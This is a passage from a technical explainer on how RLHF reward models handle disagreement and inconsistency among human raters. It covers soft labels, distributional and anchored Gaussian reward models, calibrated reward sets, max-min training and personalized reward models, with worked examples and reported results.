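In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether many labels express a settled attitude. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, where people answer without an opinion, and from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. They also look for measurement errors, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.

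In PRISM, one person saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to non-attitudes. These are mostly judgements of greetings and plain facts, which few people have strong feelings about, so they reveal little about how the same people would respond to gore.

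The paper's overall inconsistency rate for PRISM is also hard to interpret. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%, the same person gave inconsistent scores. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have had good reason to score two different responses differently.

Their analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, comes closer to testing for reversals. For four pairs of prompts, a researcher decided in advance which one was more harmful. Both prompts in one pair asked for a scene of children tormenting a cat, and the more severe one also asked for the cat's injuries and decline. In 31 of 392 judgements by 100 people, the person rated the milder prompt more than 15 points above the more severe one. One person gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the more severe one 6.

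By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 judgements differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The odds in favour of the expected order were only 3.4 to 1, and about 2 to 1 for the cat prompts. If people had sharp thresholds and agreed with the researcher's ranking, reversals should have been much rarer. However, the differences in severity may have been small, and some people may have ranked the prompts differently. The remaining 65% of judgements put the two prompts within 15 points of each other. We would expect this from someone who finds both prompts unacceptable, but also from someone who isn't paying attention to the difference.

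#### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they group prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They calculate how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, then divide this by how much that person's ratings vary within random groups of the same number of prompts. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

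This measure can make a sharp threshold look like noise. Suppose half the prompts in every theme are mild and half are severe, and a person rates all the mild ones 0 and all the severe ones 100. Their ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so their ratio is about 1. By this measure, they would appear to have no real preference, although they never contradict themselves. By contrast, someone who rates every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 would look perfectly consistent, even if they ignore differences in severity within a theme.

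Raters with a below-median ratio also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the rest may therefore remove people who distinguish mild from severe prompts and keep those who object to a whole subject. In the appendix, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. A changed majority shows that the two halves judge differently, but it doesn't show that either half is wrong.

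#### Choices that people don't remember making

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their answer has been switched. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times for each participant, that page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One praised a swapped response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

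The result is a reason to be cautious about people's explanations, including the psychiatrists' accounts of their own standards. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because participants judged ordinary chatbot responses and may have cared little about the difference between them. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps when the subject was their moral or political attitudes. A better test would swap the two responses in a boundary pair, since someone who rejects graphic violence would probably notice if a graphic response were shown as their choice.

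#### Thresholds that move

A threshold can be sharp at any moment and still change over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer the hypothesis, still to be tested, that stress or distressing work may shift what raters reward. If a person's threshold is 0.5 on some days and 0.7 on others, they may accept a response scoring 0.6 about half the time, so their acceptance curve looks gradual when averaged across days. Their answers would agree within a session but differ between sessions. Developers can check for this by repeating some items on the same day and others on a later day.

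#### Broken cutoffs

People may also accept something beyond a limit they have stated. Swait's work on consumer choice, for example, treats cutoffs as soft limits that people sometimes cross at some loss of value. Such a choice is inconsistent with absolute priority but consistent with a sharp jump in value. In the running example, the three people with the lower threshold value B at −5. If better writing added 6 to B's value, B would be worth 1 to them, compared with 0.3 for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would then choose B 67% of the time, even though their liking still drops abruptly at 0.5.

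A stated limit can also be inaccurate, as Truong and colleagues' comparison of reported and estimated cutoffs suggests. To separate these explanations, developers can ask people for their limits, then show them responses that vary independently in severity and quality. People whose stated limit is inaccurate will accept responses beyond it even when the quality is ordinary. People with a soft limit will accept such responses only when the quality is high, and people who give the limit absolute priority will reject them at any quality.

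#### How many items to repeat

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Suppose developers repeat 20 items, four at each of the five levels from the start of this section. A person with a sharp threshold who slips 5% of the time has an 88% chance of changing at most three answers, compared with about 5% for someone from the random group.

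Twenty repeats can therefore identify most people who answer at random. They are less useful for measuring how sharp a threshold is, because most randomly chosen items lie so far from it that people answer them the same way each time. Developers can measure sharpness better with the same number of labels by first roughly locating each person's threshold, then repeating several items just below and just above it.

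## Models that keep disagreement without knowing who disagreed

Many developers inherit pooled labels and can't ask the same people repeated questions. They can still preserve more disagreement than a majority vote does, most simply by training on soft labels.

### Soft labels in the ordinary loss

If a share p of people prefer B to A, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair becomes

loss = −p × log σ(r(B) − r(A)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(A) − r(B))

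This loss is lowest when the reward gap reproduces the share p exactly. In the running example, that gap is 0.85, whereas training on the majority label would push it towards infinity.

The soft label records how evenly people split but not why. Each of the groups below produces a 70% share for B, and therefore the same reward gap:

| Ten people choosing between A and B | Fitted gap | Chance that a person changes their answer when asked twice | Share who would say "neither" if allowed |
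|---|---|---|---|
| Seven always pick B, and three always pick A because B is over their threshold | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |
| All ten mildly prefer B and pick it 70% of the time | 0.85 | 42% | 0% |
| Four always pick B, and six reject both and toss a coin | 0.85 | 30% | 60% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall share of choices each option gets. Developers can measure how much of the disagreement is lasting by asking the same person twice, and how many people had no preference by offering a "neither" option. They need both to tell all three groups apart. Two different people disagree 42% of the time in every row, so the lasting part is 42% minus the rate at which individuals contradict themselves.

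The groups also need different remedies. The first needs different responses for different people, the second can share B, and the third needs a better pair of candidates. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues gave a program 512 anonymous labels per pair and asked it to choose between such remedies. It did little better than chance until they added repeated labels and a "neither" option. Real datasets often have about four labels per pair, so developers could probably identify the right remedy only for a whole class of similar pairs.

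### Distributional preference learning

B's record against several responses can show that it is divisive, which a single pair can't. In the four-response example from the discussion of Borda count, everyone accepts C (severity 0.45) and rejects D (severity 0.95). C always beats A, and A always beats D. B beats A and C 70% of the time each, and D 85% of the time. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce this record. If C scores far enough above A to win every time, and B scores only slightly above A, then C should almost always beat B, but it wins only 30% of the time.

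Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their Borda count theorem, gives each response a range of possible scores. To predict a choice between two responses, the model in effect draws a score independently for each and predicts the response with the higher score. Training adjusts the ranges to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

In the mean-and-variance version, the scores of each response follow a bell curve. The network outputs its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If people preferred a to b, the loss is

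−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%.

The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores u₁, u₂ and so on, and the network outputs a probability for each. The loss adds up every combination of scores in which a wins:

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ P(uᵢ | a) × P(uⱼ | b) × w(i, j)

The weight w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

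Both versions can reproduce the record of the four responses:

| Response | Mean of the bell curve | Standard deviation | Categorical version with levels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | just above 0 | almost 0 | always 3 |
| A | 0 | almost 0 | always 2 |
| B | 0.52 | 1 | 4 with probability 70%, 1 with probability 30% |
| D | −0.51 | almost 0 | always 1 |

The wide range correctly marks B as the divisive response, and the categorical fit also shows the two camps, although other ways of spreading the lower 30% fit equally well. Neither version recovers how much the three people dislike B. Both give B the highest average score of the four responses, but its true mean value is −1.01, well below those of A and C. A wide range also doesn't show the cause of the disagreement, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count erratic judgement as hidden context too.

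#### Measuring hidden context

The researchers summarise the effect of hidden context in a whole dataset with a number called r²:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

A value of 1 means the text explains all the variation in scores. The measure was tested on a dataset in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model's input did not indicate which criterion applied.

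| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as it should. However, mixed criteria gave an r² of 0.53 in one version, and a single criterion gave the same value in the other, so no fixed value of r² signals a problem. Developers can use r² to compare datasets under the same version.

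#### Optimising a low quantile

Developers can also use the ranges to be cautious, by ranking responses on a low quantile instead of the mean, such as the 1% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Using the mean, the categorical model scored the unsafe answer higher 32% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Using the 1% quantile, it did so only 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, about two points below the ordinary model's.

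Ranking responses by a very low quantile can be too cautious when people have thresholds. In the bell-curve fit above, B's 1% quantile is −1.8, so B ranks below D. A language model trained on this ranking would be more likely to write a response that all ten people reject than one that seven enjoy. Any quantile between 15% and 30% gives the more sensible order C, A, B, D, but that range depends on the size of the minority, which varies by response.

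### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Like a Bradley-Terry model, the mean-and-variance model (often called a Gaussian reward model) has no fixed zero. It also has no fixed unit. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices the same, so the scale cannot be identified from comparisons.

If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the reward scale's unit and zero can both differ between prompts. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another then doesn't mean that people disagree more about the first. Even r² is unreliable when developers calculate it over many prompts, because shifting each prompt's means by a different amount changes r² without changing any predicted choice.

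Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two extra labels per response. The labels record whether the response's score is above a low cutoff τ₁ and whether it is above a higher cutoff τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, then

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s)

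Now let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂. This gives two linear equations:

r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂

Subtracting the second from the first removes r:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s × z₁

With the cutoffs at 0 and 1, two responses might look like this:

| | Above 0 | Above 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation s | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
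| Response Y | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

X and Y have the same mean, but scores for Y vary twice as much. One cutoff would give only one equation for two unknowns.

The training loss is the soft-label loss on comparisons plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels, which sort responses into low, middle and high. The researchers prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as data accumulate. The proof assumes that both vary smoothly with the numerical representation of the text. A large crowd with many different thresholds may satisfy this assumption, but in the running example the mean value jumps at severities 0.5 and 0.9.

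#### The experiments

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets with several labels per pair. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of them, MultiPref, and tested on two benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% |
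| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian, two anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

On two of the other datasets, the anchored models also led on PPE-P, by up to about two points. Without anchors, the Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened this correlation. When the researchers trained a language model on the rewards, the unanchored Gaussian model's rewards soon led to worse responses, while the anchored models' rewards did not. Another reward model scored those responses, so the result doesn't show that people with low thresholds were better off.

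The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek judge, not from the people who made the comparisons. The researchers used one of these to score each response, then set the cutoffs at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The cutoffs are therefore the same for everyone and unrelated to anyone's personal threshold. Each response also gets one verdict from one judge, so the labels show how predictable that judge is from the text, which may differ from how much people disagree. None of the baselines received the judges' scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model.

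Developers could instead ask people whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good. Anonymous answers would be enough, and q₁ would then be the share of people who accept the response.

#### A bell curve for two camps

Even with labels from people, the bell curve may be the wrong shape. In the running example, seven people value B at 0.7 and three value it at −5. With cutoffs at 0 and 0.5, 70% of people are above both, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula for s divides by zero. If sampling error changes the share above 0 to 71%, the formula gives a mean of about 9.5 and a standard deviation of about 17, instead of the true −1.01 and 2.6. A trained network would probably give less extreme numbers, since it also has to fit the comparisons, but a bell curve has only one peak and can't represent separate groups at 0.7 and −5.

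A categorical model can predict a distribution over ratings with two peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds such a model from a language model's own probabilities for a list of ratings, and ties parts of the list to the labels "good", "normal" and "bad". The paper reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models on benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that a second peak corresponds to a real group of people.

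Another weakness of both shapes is that the model draws the two scores in a comparison independently. Suppose a new response, E, has severity 0.75. The seven people slightly prefer E to B, and the other three reject both and choose at random, so E wins 85% of the time. A categorical model that puts E at a new top level with probability 70% and at the bottom with probability 30% predicts only 74.5%, because independent draws allow for people who accept B but reject E as too graphic, and for people who do the opposite, although neither kind exists in this example.

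### Sets of reward functions

Keeping several complete reward functions avoids this problem, because each one scores all the responses from a single point of view. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair of responses, the set's prediction is the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher. The set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between this prediction and the true share of people who prefer the first response is at most ε on average.

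In the running example, a function with weight 0.7 could rank the responses E, B, C, A, D. The other 0.3 would go to functions that put C and A first, split evenly among the possible orders of the rejected responses. Together, these functions predict every share correctly, including the 85% for E over B.

A small set of people's preferences is enough to keep the average error low. If developers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error for a pair with share p would be p(1 − p) / k, so 25 people would bring it to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. But the average error can be low even when the set leaves out a small minority. If 3% of people have a very low threshold, a random sample of eight people will include none of them 78% of the time. Leaving them out adds a squared error of only 0.0009 on the pairs where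 everyone else agrees.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible function does. They want to exclude extreme views that most people would reject. On pairs like A and B, the three people's function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and the majority's function 30%. The strictest cutoff their theorem allows is twice the lowest achievable disagreement, and under that cutoff the three people's function would count as an outlier. Developers should check whose preferences a function represents before they delete it.

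Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so the researchers build the set step by step. They train a reward model on the soft labels, train the next one on the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that predicts either 0% or 100% for every pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because an ordinary reward model with a gap of 0.85 already predicts 70%. The set's main advantage is that developers can train a separate language model on each reward model and let users choose between them. If developers instead pick a reward model at random for each request, the three people still get B 70% of the time.

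#### The missing link between judgements

A set can match every share without matching any actual person. Suppose people compare a gory story with a mild one, and a profane joke with a clean one. Everyone firmly prefers the stronger version unless it is over their threshold, and 30% reject it each time. Two very different populations fit these results:

| | Reject only gore | Reject only profanity | Reject both | Accept both |
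|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Population 2 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |

A set of functions built for Population 1 would be perfectly calibrated for Population 2. But a user who chose the function without gore would also lose the profanity, even though nobody in Population 2 wants both removed. Developers could tell the two populations apart by collecting two labels from each person and counting how many people reject both.

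In a related result, Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can reliably estimate from anonymous labels how much people's reward gaps vary. M-estimators are a broad class of methods that choose parameters by minimising an average loss. Reliable estimation becomes possible with pairs of labels from the same person.

### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few types of people, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards:

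P(A over B) = w₁ × σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂ × σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)) + …

The weight w₁ is the share of people of type 1, and r₁ is that type's reward function. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Developers can hope to recover two types only if they have at least as many shares as unknowns. With n responses, each type has n − 1 unknown reward gaps, and the weight is also unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1) / 2 shares, each of which gives one equation. Four responses give six shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that five responses are enough except in rare special cases.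 Four are enough if people pick the best of three or rank all the responses.

This is less helpful in practice because the theorem assumes that developers know the exact share for every pair among the same five responses, whereas a typical reward-modelling dataset compares each response only once. It also assumes exactly two types. In the gore and profanity example, Population 1 is the only population with two firmly choosing types that fits the data. A two-type model would therefore give the wrong answer for Population 2, which has three types, and developers wouldn't notice the error from the fit because the model would fit the data perfectly.

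If the number of types has no limit, comparisons of two responses are not enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that developers then need rankings of three or more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues about direct preference optimisation.

Suppose half of a population ranks three responses mild, medium, graphic, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them medium, graphic, mild, and the other half mild, graphic, medium. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks the medium response top, while half of the second does. Rankings show this difference because each one contains several comparisons by the same person.

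Knowing the severities can partly make up for missing rankings. If everyone's liking rises with severity up to some point and falls after it, the second population is impossible. The share who prefer mild to medium must then equal the share whose favourite is mild. This works for one quality at a time, and it doesn't link a person's judgement of gore to their judgement of profanity.

### Max-min training over groups

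Once developers have a reward function for each group, they still have to decide how to train one language model for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. They first sort people into groups. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person, but an anonymous code for each rater is enough. The procedure starts with one reward model per group, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the labels from the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. In a test with 60 users simulated by GPT-4, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

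The language model's training then maximises

the lowest average reward of any group − β × (distance from the reference model)

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to please that group.

The researchers also measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. When the two groups were the same size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. In one test, a language model trained with such a reward model beat the untrained version 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, the figures were 58% and 60%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

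In the running example, let x be the share of B in the output. Ignoring the distance term, the seven people have an average reward of 0.3 + 0.4x, and the three have 0.3 − 5.3x. The lower of the two is highest when x is 0, so max-min training produces a model that always writes A. The three people never get the response they strongly reject, but each of the other seven gets 0.4 less reward than if the model always wrote B.

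The outcome also depends on the arbitrary constants that Shirali and colleagues object to in worst-off rules. For example, adding 10 to the three people's rewards would make a model trained with max-min always write B. Developers need a common reference point, such as the border between acceptable and unacceptable, to determine who is worst off.

Another objection is that the minimum ignores group size, so a very small group can control the outcome. Suppose an eleventh person has a threshold of 0.2 and values A, B and C at −5, and a bland version with severity 0.1 is worth 0.1 to everyone. This person's influence depends on the number of groups. If they count as their own group, a model trained with max-min always writes the bland version, even if there are ten million other people instead of ten. If developers allow only two groups, the procedure assigns this person to one of the larger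 ones, where one person's labels hardly affect the reward model.

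## Models that give each person a reward function

Developers who know which labels came from the same person can build a personal reward model instead of modeling only a few groups. Its score depends on the user as well as the prompt and response. In the running example, it could rank B first for the seven people and A first for the other three.

The main obstacle is that each person gives few labels, with a median of 19 comparisons in PRISM. Most designs therefore learn from everyone's labels together and assume that people have something in common. In the table, x is a prompt, y is a response and u is a person.

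| Design | Person u's reward | What people share | What a new person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | r_u(x, y) | Nothing | A whole model |
| User embedding | r(x, y, z_u), with a learned z_u | One reward network | A new z_u, or the average one |
| Variational preference learning | r(x, y, z_u), with z_u computed from past choices | One reward network and one way of reading choices | A few choices, no training |
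| Basis rewards | w_u1 R_1(x, y) + w_u2 R_2(x, y) + … | A few basic rewards | A few weights |
| Ideal points | −(distance from the response to u's ideal point)² | One map of all responses | A position on the map |
| Profile or past choices | r(x, y, text about u) | One way of reading the text | The text |

### Separate models and user embeddings

A separate model for each person has far more parameters than the person has labels. Several of the studies below represent a prompt and response as 4,096 numbers taken from a frozen language model. Even the simplest personal model, with one weight for each number, can typically reproduce any 19 answers perfectly, including mistakes, so a perfect fit is little evidence that it will predict the person's twentieth answer.

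Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, reduce the number of personal parameters. They start from a common model with parameters Θ₀ and give person u the parameters

Θ_u = Θ₀ + B × W_u

Everyone shares the matrix B, and each person u has their own W_u. If Θ₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and B has eight columns, W_u contains 32,768 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in a full personal matrix. The method assumes that people's models differ from the common one in a few shared ways.

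A user embedding is even smaller. It is a short list of numbers, z_u, that the reward network receives along with the prompt and response. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each person's embedding is a general embedding plus a personal deviation. Someone who has given no labels gets the general embedding, and so the same rewards as any other newcomer.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which computes each person's embedding instead of storing it. A second network, the encoder, turns a person's past comparisons into a range of plausible embeddings. During training, the reward network receives random draws from this range, so it learns to give sensible rewards for new embeddings. The method needs only a few comparisons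 from a new person and no further training.

The reward network can also learn to ignore the embedding. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this happens when comparisons are sparse and the reward network is too flexible. The model then gives everyone the same rewards. Developers can check for this by swapping in another person's embedding and seeing whether the scores change.

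### Basis rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each person as a mixture of a few basis rewards:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 R_1(x, y) + w_u2 R_2(x, y) + …

Each person has their own weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. In the paper's experiments, each basis reward is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that represent the text. Training adjusts the basis rewards and everyone's weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's choices. For a new person, developers keep the basis rewards fixed and fit only that person's weights.

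Suppose R_1 equals a response's severity s and R_2 equals −s. Someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has the reward 0.8s and prefers more graphic responses. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has the reward −0.6s and prefers milder ones. With R_1 alone, everyone would have the same reward. The weights also limit how strongly anyone can prefer one response to another, because a mixture's reward gap can't exceed the largest gap among the basis rewards. To reproduce the gap of 5.3 that the three people with the low threshold have between A and B, at least one basis reward needs a gap that large.

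Having few weights reduces the risk of fitting a person's mistaken answers but doesn't remove it. If someone answered 19 comparisons by tossing a coin, eight unrestricted weights could reproduce all 19 answers about 24% of the time. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, this would almost never happen.

### Ideal points

In Chen and colleagues' method, PAL, each person has an ideal point on a map of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it:

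r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

The function f is the same for everyone and learns where to place responses on the map. The ideal point a_u is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so a new person again needs only a few weights. A person who hasn't given any labels can start from the average of existing users.

An ideal point can represent someone who enjoys vivid writing but not extreme gore, because their reward rises up to the ideal point and then falls. But the reward falls gradually and equally on both sides. If the map shows only severity and a person's ideal point is 0.45, they like a response at 0.6 as much as A at 0.3, whereas someone with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the response at 0.6. The function f can stretch parts of the severity scale, but it stretches them the same way for everyone.

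A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, which suits people whose thresholds change from prompt to prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their basis-reward formula.

### Profiles and past choices

Developers can also prompt a language model with a written description of the person, or with some of the person's past comparisons, to predict what the person would like. This requires no parameters specific to that person.

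*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on people and conversations absent from the training data. An AI judge predicted which of two responses a person had preferred in PRISM. It was right 56.3% of the time with no information about the person, 54.0% to 57.5% with written profiles from earlier methods and general language models, and 54.4% to 56.5% with one to five past choices. The paper's own method matches a person's past choices to a shared list of "personas", then generates a description for the current prompt. This raised accuracy to 59.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

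Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found one reason why past choices help so little. They trained reward models to use past comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The swapped labels describe a person with the opposite taste, yet the models kept 86% of their initially correct predictions. The models did use the comparisons, since including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before.

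The paper's remedy is test-time training, which changes some of the model's weights for each person. For each past comparison, the update is

W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal numbers for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction linked to higher reward, and η is the step size. The update raises the reward of new responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers it for those that resemble the rejected one. It requires no repeated training, and the prompt no longer has to include the past comparisons.

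Wang and colleagues prove that swapping all of a person's labels exactly reverses the personal adjustment when only one layer is adapted. In their experiments, which adapted several layers, the swap changed 78% of initially correct predictions.

Another approach learns from what people have written. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, trained a small network to choose among candidate responses using the language model's internal representations of the query, the user's profile and each candidate. It beat four general reward models on all nine datasets, measured by word overlap with a text the user had written. People may enjoy reading things they would never write, so this overlap doesn't show which responses they would accept.

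### Reward Basis Decomposition

A personal reward model can beat a general one simply because it learned more about what everyone likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two contributions. Their formula splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

The vector e(x, y) contains the 4,096 numbers that represent the text, and each column of V is a basis reward. The weights w are the same for everyone, and d_u is person u's deviation from them. Together, V and w give a population direction, which is a single set of weights on the 4,096 numbers. Setting every d_u to zero leaves only this direction, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal deviations contribute.

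These weights, unlike LoRe's, can be negative, so one person can like what another dislikes even with a single basis reward. The individual basis rewards are not identifiable, because developers can mix the columns of V and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. Developers therefore shouldn't label one column "gore" and interpret a person's weight on it as their attitude to gore.

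#### A test on synthetic people

The researchers first tested the method on 60 synthetic people with known preferences over ten qualities. All of them judged responses from the same pool, and for 37% of distinct pairs, at least two people disagreed. These are the results from one split of the data:

| Scoring direction | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52% |
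| The person's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The person's true direction | 100% |

Averaged over four runs, a person's own direction predicted their choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than a randomly chosen other person's. With one basis reward, LoRe scored 51% and the new method 89%, which confirms that negative weights help. The method was worse at identifying people than at predicting their choices. In a separate test, it matched only about half of the synthetic people to their true direction.

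#### The results on real people

On PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own direction predicted their choices no more accurately than another person's direction did. The most detailed tests used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The method predicted about 67% of their choices, three percentage points more than the existing reward model. Removing the personal part for everyone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

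Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on large personal deviations had suppressed them, but removing the penalty didn't help. Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't help either.

They also fitted the model to 140 people and adapted it to 60 new ones:

| Comparisons from each new person | Population direction alone | After fitting a personal part | Difference in points |
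|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personal fitting never beat the population direction. With few comparisons, it probably fitted noise.

The researchers planted a personal preference in PRISM to test whether the method could have found one in real data. They split people into two groups and altered the representations of the responses so that one group preferred more of a certain quality and the other preferred less. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it.

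The planted preference was very strong. At the lowest strength reported, it was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would account for only about 1/64 of the typical difference, so the planted preference would be about 32 times as large. The method also only had to learn which of two opposite groups each person belonged to. The test shows that 15 comparisons are enough to find an obvious preference, but it gives little evidence about subtle ones.

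#### The bug behind LoRe's results

While reproducing LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in its published code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text contained extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response from its formatting, without learning anything about the person. Correcting the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, which was no better than the existing reward model's.

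The LoRe paper reports 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for both existing and new users, although new users supplied fewer than four examples each on average. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that a bug had affected the published accuracies. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones.

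### Why the personal part added nothing

One explanation is that these datasets contain little stable personal preference. Many PRISM comparisons concern ordinary answers, and people sometimes gave the same greeting very different scores. Still, the population direction didn't explain a third of the choices in Community Alignment, so adding a personal part could have improved the predictions. Those choices may reflect inconsistent answers or preferences that depend on the prompt.

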